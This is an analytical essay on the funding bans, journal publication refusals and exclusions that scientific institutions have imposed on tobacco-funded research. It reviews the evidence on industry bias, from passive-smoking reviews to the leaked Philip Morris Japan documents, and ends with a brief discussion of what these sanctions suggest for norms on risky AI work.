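# Professional Sanctions on Tobacco-Funded Science and Their Lessons for Norms on AI Work

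## Tobacco-funded research and the sanctions against it

Cigarette companies have paid for scientific research since the 1950s, in their own laboratories, at universities and through grant-giving bodies they set up. Since the 1990s, some medical journals, universities, research charities and scientific societies have refused the companies' money, papers or staff. These refusals are community sanctions, which are penalties that a profession imposes through its own institutions, without the force of law. Some AI researchers are considering similar measures against work they think dangerous, and they can study about thirty years of experience with the tobacco sanctions.

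### Why cigarette companies paid for science

By late 1953 two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and newspapers had reported the findings. On 14 December Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, gathered the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York to meet the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to the 15th. In a memo of 24 December, Hill & Knowlton called the cancer findings "a serious problem of public relations".

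Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* that John Hill, the firm's head, persuaded the executives to fund science rather than shun it or attack the scientists. Funding scientists who doubted that smoking was harmful would create a controversy, and smokers could keep smoking while the experts argued.

The tobacco companies announced the plan on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and pledged money for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". They also promised to put "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge, advised by a board of disinterested scientists.

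The Tobacco Industry Research Committee handed out this money. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below the firm's offices in the Empire State Building. In 1959 the committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, with no mention of smoking. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero uses company papers to show that industry lawyers made many of the council's funding decisions from 1966. One of those lawyers, Ernest Pepples of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that the council was originally "organized as a public relations effort."

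The council had well-respected researchers on its advisory board, and a biologist with a grant to study heredity could do good work on heredity, so the grantees were not necessarily frauds. This is part of why the arrangement was useful to the companies and why the later sanctions are hard to judge.

Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, when debate had shifted to secondhand smoke and the companies feared restrictions on where people could smoke. Between 1989 and 1993, the center gave about $11.2 million to projects that a science advisory board had reviewed, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4 million to projects that its directors, who were tobacco executives, reviewed themselves, and almost two-thirds of those dealt with secondhand smoke. Bero interprets the board-reviewed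 projects as giving the companies credibility and the director-reviewed ones as producing material for hearings and lawsuits.

The Philip Morris External Research Program began in 2000, after a legal settlement had closed both older bodies. Hedley (2004) points out in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* that the program opened in the Center's old Maryland offices, under the same director.

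### Funding bans, publication refusals and exclusion

Under a funding ban, a university, department or research charity refuses money from a named source. In January 2018, for instance, the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada announced that their schools would not work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Philip Morris International had created the foundation the year before and promised it $80 million a year for 12 years. *Heated tobacco products* reports that the deans counted the foundation's money as tobacco money. They were treating the foundation as a third-party funder, an organisation that passes on a company's money under another name.

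Publication refusal is a journal's or conference's rule against considering work because of who paid for it or who employs its authors. In *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010), the *PLoS Medicine* editors announced that they would no longer consider a paper if a tobacco company had supported the study or the researchers, in whole or in part.

Exclusion means barring people from membership, peer review or meetings because of their employer or funder. The World Conference on Tobacco or Health has kept out people who work for the industry or take its support since 1990, according to Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

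In practice the categories overlap, and a rule about papers can become a rule about people. When the journal *Tobacco Control* stopped accepting tobacco-funded research in 2013, its editor wrote that it would also turn away authors who accept tobacco funding, whatever their paper was about (Malone (2013), in *Changing Tobacco Control's policy on tobacco industry-funded research*). BMJ Group (2024) likewise extended its refusal to authors with personal financial ties to the industry, though its *Tobacco industry funding policy* lets editors make exceptions, such as for an opinion article by a former tobacco company employee.

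Organizations that restrict tobacco funding also have to define "the tobacco industry". The American Medical Association's policy of the 1990s exempted companies partly or wholly owned by a tobacco firm if they did nothing to promote tobacco, so a biscuit maker could qualify. The Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco (SRNT), the field's international scientific society, defines the industry much more broadly. Its current rules include partly owned subsidiaries, public relations and law firms, and private foundations that have ever received money from a cigarette manufacturer. They exclude a maker of nicotine products without tobacco leaf, unless a tobacco company owns a share of it.

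The main alternative to sanctions is disclosure, in which authors state their funding and financial interests and readers judge for themselves. SRNT relied on it for years. Its 2003 policy, reprinted in the summary of the American Legacy Foundation's *Tobacco Funding & Scientific Research Workshop*, required officers and committee members to declare three years of funding from tobacco companies, drug companies, government agencies and charities. Disclosure treats every funder alike, so anyone who instead sanctions one funder should explain why they chose that one.

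In the same editorial, the *PLoS Medicine* editors cited a review of trials of nicotine replacement therapy in which 51% of the industry-funded trials found a significant effect on quitting, compared with 22% of the others. Drug company funding also seemed to go with favourable results, yet the editors continued to accept papers funded by drug companies, so bias alone can't have been their reason for refusing tobacco-funded papers. They argued that tobacco has no possible health benefit, which makes health research paid for by its makers "essentially advertising", and that the companies had a long record of distorting science.

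There are reasonable objections to refusing tobacco-funded research. Truth Initiative (2025), formerly the American Legacy Foundation, lists the usual ones in its model policy for journals: refusal is censorship, journals will go on to refuse research funded by other industries, and transparency has worked well enough. *The BMJ* once rejected a ban as censorship. Gavin Yamey had argued for that position, but he and other *PLoS Medicine* editors later abandoned it.

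Malone replies to supporters of disclosure that a funding statement helps only with the papers that are submitted. Companies will allow the submission of work they expect to serve them and withhold the rest, and readers can't learn about the withheld studies from a funding statement. This seems right, but it is less clear that refusing tobacco-funded papers solves the problem, since a journal that rejects the research companies are willing to publish still learns nothing about what they withhold.

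A third proposal was an independent institution that would take industry money and distribute it on scientific merit. About 75 people, some from the tobacco companies, discussed it in New Orleans in February 2003. They noted that scientists were short of funds for work on harm reduction (lowering the damage of smoking by moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products). They did not agree on whether the institution was feasible or even desirable.

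### How a sanction might change a company's conduct

If a profession refuses to cooperate with a cigarette company, the company could plausibly change its behavior because it loses needed expertise, its place in respected journals, or public legitimacy, or because it has trouble recruiting.

Sanctions can affect a company most directly by denying it expertise. Shortly before launching its new grant program, Philip Morris invited applications from nine members of an expert committee that was preparing a report on harm reduction for the US Food and Drug Administration. One of them, the pathologist Adi Gazdar, planned to apply, but the president of his institution, Kern Wildenthal, stopped him on the ground that the program was "for the benefit of the company and under the company's control", according to *Tobacco Company Efforts*, an article on how the industry tried to influence the committee's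 report. Philip Morris lost one applicant, but such a loss matters only if a company needs people it can't replace, and a company with its own laboratories and a large budget can replace many.

Journals matter because tobacco companies, as Bero describes, cited their own funded research to regulators and the press, and a paper in a good journal carries more weight there than one in the proceedings of a sponsored symposium. SRNT's *Facilitated Discussion 1 Report* (2025) records the arguments that publishing industry research under the society's name gives it "undue credibility" and that a ban leaves companies free to present it elsewhere. But a ban can only cut off access that companies have, and *PLoS Medicine* had not published any tobacco-funded papers between its founding in 2004 and its refusal in 2010, while Malone wrote that *Tobacco Control* very rarely received one. If those two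 journals' rules affected the companies, they probably did so by some means other than keeping papers out.

If sanctions affect tobacco companies in another way, it is most likely by denying them legitimacy. Malone notes that Philip Morris's long-term plan to rebuild its reputation explicitly included renewing ties with reputable scientists. One of the company's criteria for judging grant applications was whether the research would enhance its credibility. Matthes and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2021 Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco listed 213 outside scientific events that their people had attended, and showed 356 posters at 118 of them. The companies evidently value being seen among scientists. It is unclear whether they would sell fewer cigarettes, or sell them more honestly, if scientists shunned them, and legitimacy is much harder to measure than the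 number of papers.

Sanctions may also make it harder for tobacco companies to recruit scientists. If a young toxicologist would lose her society membership, her place at a conference and access to several journals by joining a cigarette company, the company may have to pay her more or settle for someone else. This effect is plausible, and exclusion is the sanction best suited to producing it. Oddly, neither the *PLoS Medicine* editorial nor Malone's mentions it.

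Those editorials say little about changing the companies. The *PLoS Medicine* editors did not want to be "part of the machinery" that improves the industry's reputation, or to rely on its publication fees. Malone said she would reconsider if the companies took cigarettes off the market, but she saw no sign that they planned to. An editor who only wants to avoid involvement with the industry achieves that when the rule takes effect, but one who wants the companies to act differently has to worry about displacement, the movement of sanctioned work to other journals, countries, funders or in-house laboratories, where outsiders may see less of it.

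### Three kinds of risky AI work

People who propose sanctions on "risky AI work" can mean quite different things by it. The three relevant here are frontier AI work, AI for weapons, and company-funded research that bears on AI policy.

Frontier AI work is research and engineering that makes the most capable general-purpose AI models more capable. A critic who fears such models has more to fear from a correct result than from a botched one, so the worry about distorted science, which was central to the case against tobacco-funded research, barely applies. A company also doesn't need a journal's permission to train a model and sell it.

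People who object to AI for weapons object to how the technology is used and often to who buys it. The same image-recognition method can serve a hospital or a missile. The buyer is typically a government, which can fund the work itself and which many researchers think they have a duty to help defend. A profession that refuses this work opposes a state's defence policy as well as a firm.

Policy research funded by AI companies is the closest parallel, though an imperfect one, to the work the Council for Tobacco Research paid for, because in both cases the seller funds studies of its product's harms or of the rules that might govern it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives have reversed the tobacco method. In this account, cigarette makers said the evidence of harm was too weak, while AI executives talk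 up a future catastrophe and so draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The article is an opinion piece that infers the motive largely from timing and from what the executives stood to gain, and it has no evidence comparable to the tobacco industry's Plaza Hotel memo. But if Kayser-Bril is even partly right, a rule against manufacturing doubt about a product's harms would not stop companies from using alarm about future risks to distract from present ones.

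### The main sanctions, 1995 to 2024

Journals imposed most of the sanctions in these years. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* gives dates for several of their rules. *Protecting BMJ journals content from tobacco industry influence* (2024) lists the five BMJ journals that acted in 2013, including *Tobacco Control*.

| Year | Who acted | Sanction | What they refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
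| 1995 | American Thoracic Society journals | Publication refusal | Tobacco-funded research | Malone |
| 2001 | SRNT | Funding ban | Industry support for the society; members advised not to take it | American Legacy Foundation |
| 2004 | International Society for the Prevention of Tobacco Induced Diseases | Publication refusal | Tobacco-funded work at meetings or in print | Hedley |
| 2010 | *PLoS Medicine* | Publication refusal | Papers with tobacco support for the study or the researchers | *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* |
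| 2013 | *Tobacco Control* | Publication refusal | Tobacco-funded work, and authors who accept tobacco funding | Malone |
| 2013 | *The BMJ*, *Heart*, *Thorax*, *BMJ Open* | Publication refusal | Tobacco-funded research | Tobacco in Australia |
| 2014 | *European Journal of Public Health* | Publication refusal | Tobacco-funded work | Tobacco in Australia |
| 2018 | 17 North American schools of public health | Funding ban | Money from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | *Heated tobacco products* |
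| 2021 | SRNT | Exclusion | Employees of tobacco companies and of e-cigarette firms they own, wholly or in part | Matthes and colleagues |
| 2024 | All BMJ journals | Publication refusal | Tobacco-funded work, and authors with personal financial ties | BMJ Group |

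## Internal documents and comparisons of funded with independent studies

Journals and universities have the best case for refusing tobacco money if that money distorted the science it paid for. Some researchers have tested this by comparing the conclusions of funded and independent studies. Others have read internal tobacco company documents that became public through litigation or leaks. The comparisons show a very large gap between the conclusions of the two groups of studies, and the documents explain part of it.

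### Reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made the best-known comparison in a 1998 *JAMA* article, *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*. They wanted to know why reviewers who could all read the same studies disagreed about whether other people's smoke makes non-smokers ill.

Barnes and Bero searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors, who did not know the hypotheses or who had written the articles, scored each review's quality. The assessors and one of the researchers then sorted the conclusions into "harmful" and "not harmful". Barnes and Bero counted a review's author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the author had taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

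Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Affiliated authors wrote 29 of those 39, and only two of the reviews that found harm. So 94% of their reviews (29 of 31) concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews (10 of 75).

Barnes and Bero also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. They included quality, peer review, the disease under review and the year. Only affiliation made a clear difference, with an odds ratio of 88.4 and a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* said that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, a common misreading that treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10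 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, but the corresponding probabilities were 94% and 13%, a ratio of only about seven. The interval is wide because so few affiliated authors found harm, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

More surprisingly, a review's quality score did not predict its conclusion, although the study was too small to settle the point, with a confidence interval from below 0.1 to 67.5. Bero cites a wider review of drug company research that also found no consistent link between sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods. If this holds for tobacco, an editor can't reliably spot a slanted paper by checking its methods. That strengthens the case for a blanket rule, but it weakens the simpler claim that industry science is poorly done.

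Independent evidence, not the gap between the two groups of authors, has to settle which group is right. By 1986 both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease. The effects are small, though. A large European study in 1998 estimated that having a spouse who smokes raises a non-smoker's lung cancer risk by 16%. Flor, Anderson and Ahmad (2024), in *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, conclude that the smoke is harmful but still rate the evidence for several of the diseases as weak. A reviewer in 1985 could honestly have doubted some of these links, but it is hard to believe that 29 of 31 reviews by affiliated authors reached that view by coincidence.

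### Ninety-four e-cigarette studies

Charlotta Pisinger, Nina Godtfredsen and Anne Mette Bender made a similar comparison for e-cigarettes in *Preventive Medicine* in 2019, using 94 studies from an earlier systematic review. Glantz (2019) reprints their abstract in *E-cig industry-funded research is less likely to find harms*. All 94 studies either analysed the contents of e-cigarette liquid and vapour or tested them in laboratory experiments outside the body, so none measured illness in people who vape.

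Two assessors read the abstracts with identifying details removed and judged whether each reported harm. They judged that 95.1% of the studies whose authors had no financial conflict of interest did, compared with 39.4% of those with any conflict and 7.7% of those with tobacco industry ties. The first two percentages are consistent with 58 of 61 studies without a conflict and 13 of 33 with one. The tobacco figure could represent as few as one study in 13.

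Pisinger and colleagues defined harm broadly, as "potential harmful effects/substances", so an abstract that reported a small amount of a toxic metal in the vapour would seem to count, whatever the dose and however it compared with a cigarette. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) later summarised the result as 95.1% of unconflicted studies finding potential harm against 7.7% of studies "funded by the tobacco industry", and called the analysis a meta-analysis. But Pisinger and colleagues wrote "tobacco industry-related", which is broader than "funded", and they counted conclusions rather than pooling measurements.

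The low bar could explain part of the gap without any misconduct. An independent chemist might ask whether the vapour contains anything toxic, while a company chemist might ask whether it contains less toxic material than cigarette smoke. Both could honestly find that it does, and an assessor could then code the first abstract as harm and the second as no harm. It's doubtful that this explains the whole gap between 95% and 8%, but the coding can't rule it out.

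*The fallacy of science is science* reports a similar pattern in articles on vaping. Authors who declared ties to tobacco companies had about 30 times the odds of a result favourable to vaping, and those with ties to drug companies had roughly three times the odds. The drug company finding is hard to explain if funders simply buy the answers they want, because drug companies sell nicotine patches and gum that compete with e-cigarettes. Articles from England also had more than twice the odds of a favourable result. Something besides money seems to affect the results, perhaps the outlook of the researchers who attract funding.

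### What the companies wrote to each other

Internal documents can sometimes show what a funder intended, which comparisons of funded with independent studies can't. Millions of pages of tobacco industry documents became public through the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between US states and the major cigarette companies. Bero quotes the notes of an industry meeting in London in February 1988, where Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in every major region, organised by a national coordinator and American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive". Planning to keep a question unresolved is much less usual than hoping for a favourable answer, as many funders do.

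The papers also show how much control lawyers had over research. In 1986 J. K. Wells, corporate counsel at Brown & Williamson, advised that its affiliate British American Tobacco should "cease producing information" abroad that could help people suing the companies. Law firms chose and funded research themselves, including projects on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Between 1972 and 1991 the Council for Tobacco Research gave at least $14.6 million to "special projects", which lawyers helped to select, design and publicise.

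The Japanese Spousal Smoking Study is one example of this. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers in Japan had a higher risk of lung cancer. The industry objected that some of these wives might actually smoke. If smokers tend to marry smokers, a cancer caused by a woman's own smoking could be wrongly attributed to her husband's. The companies commissioned the Japanese study to support this objection.

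The study's named investigators were Japanese scientists. Bero and Mi-Kyung Hong found from the documents that the law firm Covington & Burling managed the project, an industry scientist supervised it, and an industry consultant, Peter Lee, helped review the design and interpret the data. The companies considered paying through the Center for Indoor Air Research as "a cover", but three of them paid directly. When the paper appeared in 1995, Lee was its only author, and he acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". The acknowledgement was true but did not mention that a law firm had run the study.

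When Hong and Bero published this history in 2002, they had evidence of hidden control but no proof that the result was wrong. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco Accused of Manipulating Study* (2002) quotes Bero as saying, "We don't really know who's accountable for the work," and reports that a tobacco company spokesman defended the study. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, later learned of Lee's paper and still had the original data. In 2005 he reported that Lee had left out data that did not support the industry's objection, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Chapman's *Research from tobacco industry affiliated authors* (2005) adds that Yano's contact at the law firm, Christopher Proctor, had since become head of science and regulation at British American Tobacco.

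This is about as strong as evidence of distortion gets, because a scientist with the raw data redid the analysis. But it is a single study, and the distortion became known only because a litigant forced the release of the files and an investigator had kept his own for ten years.

Internal documents can often show what a company tried to do, but they may not show whether it worked. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, the article on the expert committee on harm reduction, draws on about 1,000 of them. Company lawyers vetted what industry scientists told the committee, and the companies were pleased with its report. But the article acknowledges that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the companies' efforts. For most industries, outsiders have no comparable archive.

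### The Philip Morris Japan documents

Most of these papers are decades old, and Philip Morris International says it has changed. In 2016 it announced that it would replace cigarettes with newer products such as IQOS, which heats tobacco without burning it, and it describes its research as "transparent science". *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) examines 24 documents from 2012 to 2020 that a former employee of the company's Japanese affiliate leaked.

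Between 2017 and 2019, Philip Morris Japan paid for a study by academics at Kyoto University on how people in Japan use aids to quit smoking. The money went through CMIC, a contract research company that also managed Philip Morris trials of IQOS. Emails suggest that everyone involved knew where the money came from, and that Philip Morris Japan staff reviewed the study plan and proposed changes. Braznell and colleagues found no published results from the study. Two of the academics later published a paper on heated tobacco that declared past funding from CMIC but did not mention Philip Morris.

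Philip Morris Japan also paid FTI-Innovations, a consultancy whose director was a professor at the University of Tokyo, 3 million yen a month (about £20,000) from 2014 to 2019. The consultancy profiled influential doctors and scientists, introduced some of them to Philip Morris Japan, and organised a symposium at the university that Philip Morris staff attended. In June 2019 an employee complained to Philip Morris Japan's president that the director had urged staff "to keep it a secret". Philip Morris International investigated and concluded that nobody had broken its policies.

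The leak is good evidence of concealment but weaker evidence of distorted results, because there is no Kyoto paper to compare with the data, and a study of quitting aids is not an obvious way to promote IQOS. Braznell and colleagues classified the company's activities using a list of tactics drawn from past misconduct by tobacco and other companies. This method tends to find those tactics even in ordinary business practices. For example, they matched CMIC's "scientific support" on clinical trials to the tactic of controlling a study's design and analysis, but most companies that run trials buy that kind of support.

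Other evidence concerns the quality of the company's trials more directly. In 2017 Reuters reported that some participants in Japanese IQOS trials had submitted more urine than a person can produce. A later systematic review, which Braznell and colleagues cite, judged all the company's heated tobacco trials to be at high risk of bias.

### Biased conduct, biased questions and biased selection

If studies' conclusions do correlate with who funded them, the correlation could arise in at least three ways, and sanctions don't affect them equally.

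The researchers may do the work badly or dishonestly, which is biased conduct. If Yano is right, Lee's omission of data is an example. Another example is a study of ventilation and indoor smoking, funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research, in which a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data.

A funder may also choose a question whose honest answer suits it, so a study can serve the funder even if all its numbers are correct. In 2005 Philip Morris funded an Israeli study of why young women start smoking, which looked at genes, environment and psychology. According to *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019), critics noticed that the study left out tobacco advertising.

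Biased selection is harder to see. A company can find and fund scientists who already doubt that its product is harmful. Their papers will tend to favor the company even if nobody alters them, and there will be more of these papers than the scientists could have produced without the funding. Freeman and colleagues report that Philip Morris used its External Research Program partly to identify cooperative scientists.

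Neither Barnes and Bero nor Pisinger and colleagues could separate these explanations, because they compared finished papers by different people. Following the same scientists before and after they took tobacco funding would help. The internal documents show that all three kinds of bias occurred, but not how much of the gap each accounts for.

This matters because a journal can refuse to publish a study only after the research is done. Refusal works best against biased conduct, since a doctored study loses the journal's endorsement, but only if the authors disclose who paid. It would have stopped Lee's paper, which named the industry as its funder, but would probably have missed a Kyoto paper that credited CMIC.

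Refusing to publish tobacco-funded papers does less to correct bias in which questions get studied. A journal can reject a study of genes and psychology, but that doesn't fund the missing study of advertising, and the researchers have already spent their time. A university ban on tobacco funding at least takes effect before researchers choose their question.

If biased selection is the main cause, refusing to publish funded work limits the extra volume that company money buys, but it also excludes people because a company liked their views, even though they honestly reported what they believed and found. An editor may still think this worthwhile, given the industry's history, but should not describe it as removing fraud from the literature.

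### The objection that some industry studies are sound

Some members of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco object more broadly that what gets presented and published should depend mainly on scientific merit rather than on who funds or employs the researchers. They can point out that no one has shown that all industry studies are poor. Supporters of tobacco funding also argue that peer review offers enough protection.

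Braznell (2024), in *Recent Developments Relevant to Debates Around the Dissemination of Industry-Funded Science*, replies that a company can misuse even a sound study, and can still post its research on its own website for outsiders to comment on. But this is an argument about helping the industry, and it would apply even if the money had never biased a result. A reader who wants to know whether heated tobacco is less dangerous than cigarettes is still worse off without a sound study on the subject, whoever profits from it.

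A better reply is that editors often can't tell which studies are sound. If the methods look alike and the company keeps the raw data, the funder's record is some of the best information an editor has. On that view, refusing tobacco-funded papers excludes good ones along with bad, so it is worthwhile only if the bad ones are common and hard to detect. The evidence for this is strong for passive smoking but weaker for newer products, because the comparisons for those products rest on small samples and a loose definition of harm.

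Cigarette companies could do sound research. Freeman and colleagues recount that in 2016 a former head of research at Philip Morris testified about company studies from decades earlier. The studies had found that smokers who switched to "light" cigarettes compensated by smoking differently, so the switch did not improve their health. The company did not release those findings.

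## Publication counts and the effect of journal bans

An editor who can't tell whether an industry-funded study is sound or slanted can publish it with a note on who funded it, or refuse it. Editors of medical journals have argued over which to do since the mid-1990s, and some journals have switched from publishing tobacco-funded studies to refusing them. Nobody has directly measured how the refusals affected the amount of tobacco-funded research, but counts of papers and a comparison from drug trials provide some indirect evidence.

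### The American Thoracic Society and its critics

In December 1995 the American Thoracic Society, the scientific arm of the American Lung Association, decided that its two journals would stop publishing research paid for by tobacco companies. Alfred Munzer, a past president of the association, had proposed the rule two years earlier. *US journals veto tobacco funded research* (Rutter, 1996) reports that Munzer saw "only a hair width of difference" between the tobacco industry and the drug cartels, and no longer thought that disclosure and peer review were enough.

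Other editors did not immediately adopt similar bans. The deputy editor of *JAMA* said that the journal accepted articles on their scientific merit, although its editors had urged medical schools and researchers to refuse tobacco money. Marcia Angell of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said the idea had "never come up". A vice president of the American Cancer Society called tobacco-funded research biased, but the society planned no such ban for its three journals.

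The *BMJ* criticized the ban within weeks. In *Publishing research supported by the tobacco industry*, Roberts and Smith (1996) praised the society for telling its members not to take the industry's money, but called the ban on publishing industry-funded papers antiscientific. They argued that every sponsor has an agenda, and that systematically suppressing some studies would bias reviews of the field. Because peer review can't guarantee that a study is valid, they wanted journals to print the funding source and let readers decide. They also appealed to the American constitutional rule against prior restraint of the press. That argument was weak, because the rule restrains governments, and journal editors routinely reject papers.

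The point about biased conclusions is better, but it assumes that companies submit whatever they find, which Malone later doubted. Suppose a company runs ten studies, five that favour its product and five that count against it, and submits only the favourable ones. If a journal publishes them, its readers see only favourable results when the actual results are evenly split. Refusing them would also deprive readers of evidence, but it would mislead them less. If the company submitted all ten, refusal would be plainly worse than publishing.

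Some opponents of censorship were uneasy about their own position. In *Playing with smoke*, Richard Horton of *The Lancet* admitted that condemning censorship would help tobacco manufacturers who wanted to open new markets in countries such as Hungary. This made him anxious about "the validity of the libertarian argument".

### Enstrom and Kabat

The *BMJ* printed both sides of the argument in October 2000. King (2000) wrote *Why journals should not publish articles funded by the tobacco industry* for the Cancer Research Campaign, a British charity. King pointed out that tobacco companies often paid through bodies with credible names, so editors and readers did not know whose money it was. Peer reviewers at good journals might catch a bad study, but many journals lacked such reviewers, and a single distorted paper could do harm once the industry's publicists got it into newspapers.

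Gavin Yamey and Richard Smith, the *BMJ*'s editor, replied that refusing tobacco-funded work would itself be a kind of publication bias. They admitted that disclosure worked badly, since 70% of articles in journals that required it made no mention of potential conflicts of interest, though some authors may have had none to mention. They also wrote that the *BMJ* rarely published tobacco-funded work, mainly because few people submitted any.

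In May 2003 the BMJ published a study with tobacco industry funding by James Enstrom of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Geoffrey Kabat, who disclosed the funding. They used data on 118,094 Californian adults whom the American Cancer Society enrolled in 1959 and followed until 1998. According to innovations-report's *Has the health effect of passive smoking been overstated?*, they focused on 35,561 people who had never smoked and whose spouses had known smoking habits. They concluded that exposure to other people's smoke was not associated with higher mortality. Comprehensive reviews had estimated that it raised the risk of lung cancer and heart disease by 20–30%.

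The American Cancer Society, whose data they had used, rejected the conclusion. Thun (2003) called the study "fatally flawed" in *Tobacco industry publishes disinformation* because it misclassified exposure. The society had designed the survey to measure the effects of active smoking and had not collected valid estimates of how much smoke non-smokers breathed. For example, a non-smoker with a non-smoking spouse might have worked in a smoky office throughout the 1960s.

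Errors of this kind tend to hide a real effect. Suppose secondhand smoke raises a risk by 25%, and half of the supposedly unexposed group breathe it. That group's average risk is then 12.5% above the true baseline, so the exposed group's risk is only 11% higher (1.25 divided by 1.125). A study can easily miss a difference that small.

In *Comment from the editor*, Smith (2003) defended publication. He wrote that the *BMJ* had twice considered a ban and decided against it, and that "a ban would be antiscience". He thought the study had strengths, including its size and long follow-up, and complained that many critics mentioned flaws without specifying them. That complaint was fair to some of the critics but not to Thun, who had specified a flaw.

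Enstrom and Kabat have continued to defend their findings. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom (2007) reported that he and Kabat had pooled the American studies of passive smoking and heart disease deaths, and that their own results did not differ materially from the others. But the pool included their study and another analysis of the same survey. Kabat later argued, in Reason's *We Were Wrong To Panic About Secondhand Smoke*, that newer American Cancer Society data also pointed to a negligible risk.

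Both sides can use this case. When the *Journal of Epidemiology* adopted a ban in 2018, Iso, Matsuo and colleagues cited the study in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology Regarding the Relationship With the Tobacco Industry* as evidence that disclosure fails, because the authors had formally followed the rules and still published a misleading result. McKee wrote in *Background must be examined* (2003) that more had emerged about one author's links to the industry since publication. McKee, a journal editor, had once been fooled by a supposedly independent scientist who was an industry consultant.

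On the other hand, if Thun is right, the flaw was in the study's design, and a careful reviewer could have found it without knowing who funded the work. The *BMJ* had a good scientific reason to reject the paper. Under a ban, the journal would have rejected it without anyone having to find the flaw, and would also have rejected a tobacco-funded paper that had no flaw.

### The *BMJ* changes its mind

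By early 2010, *PLoS Medicine* and two sister journals had banned papers funded by the tobacco industry. Even *Tobacco Control* still accepted them, and *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* gives two reasons for this. The journal did not want the industry to call it biased, and it saw little sense in singling out tobacco when food and drug companies also had a stake in the research they funded.

In October 2013 the *BMJ* and three of its sister journals also stopped relying on disclosure. In *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry*, Godlee, Malone and colleagues (2014) answered the argument that readers can judge for themselves by saying that editors often can't detect bias and misconduct, and that funding can influence results "in invisible ways". If the bias is invisible, readers can learn from a funding statement that something may be wrong, but they can't use it to find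 or correct the problem. The editors also denied that the companies had changed, because they still sold cigarettes and leaked documents had shown in the summer of 2013 that one of them was campaigning against plain packaging in Britain.

Christopher Proctor, the former Covington & Burling contact on the Japanese spousal study, was by then chief scientific officer at British American Tobacco. He accused the editors of being antiscience and of lacking confidence in their own peer review. The second charge was accurate, since the editors had said more or less the same thing themselves.

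Smith, who had left the *BMJ*, respected the decision, but in *Arguments against publishing tobacco funded research also apply to drug industry funded research* (2013) he wrote that drug companies also corrupted research and used journals to sell products. He asked whether the editors would refuse their papers too. Smith, Gøtzsche and Groves debated the question in *Should journals stop publishing research funded by the drug industry?* (2014). Smith and Peter Gøtzsche noted that tobacco-funded research was comparatively rare, while drug companies paid for two-thirds of the clinical trials in major journals and spent millions on reprints. Banning drug company papers might therefore ruin a journal, whereas banning tobacco papers costs it almost nothing.

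Trish Groves replied for the *BMJ* that drugs, unlike cigarettes, are meant to improve health. The *PLoS Medicine* editors had made much the same argument in 2010. Groves denied that the journal's income from drug companies explained the difference. She conceded that the *BMJ* could have set tough conditions for tobacco-funded research, as it had for drug trials, whose authors must agree to share anonymised patient data on reasonable request. But the editors had decided that the likely harms of publishing studies they couldn't trust greatly outweighed any benefit.

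This concession deserves more attention than it got. A rule that authors must hand over their raw data would target omissions like the one Yano found in Lee's paper on Japanese spouses, and would allow journals to publish the honest industry studies that a ban excludes. But it would not address the companies' wish for respectability, which seems to have concerned the editors more.

BMJ's *Smoking out Tobacco Industry-Supported Research* (2013), a post on its *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, defended the ban on more modest grounds. It accepted that the industry's past dishonesty doesn't prove that any particular new paper is unreliable, but argued that journals have no duty to publish a paper. It added that readers could put more trust in a surprising result in tobacco's favour if it appeared in a journal with a ban, because the industry hadn't paid for it.

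Opponents had warned since 1995 that other industries would be next, and the *BMJ* now also refuses research tied to fossil fuel companies. According to BMJ Group's *Ban medical research with links to the fossil fuel industry say experts*, it is the only one of the world's five leading medical journals to do so. The warning was correct in this case, but readers who think oil companies deserve the same treatment won't see that as an objection.

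### How many journals refuse

The 2013 rule covered only a minority of the *BMJ*'s sister journals. In 2024 the publisher extended it to more of those journals, to every type of article, and to authors with personal financial ties to the industry. It announced the change alongside an investigation by *The BMJ* and The Investigative Desk, a Dutch group of investigative journalists.

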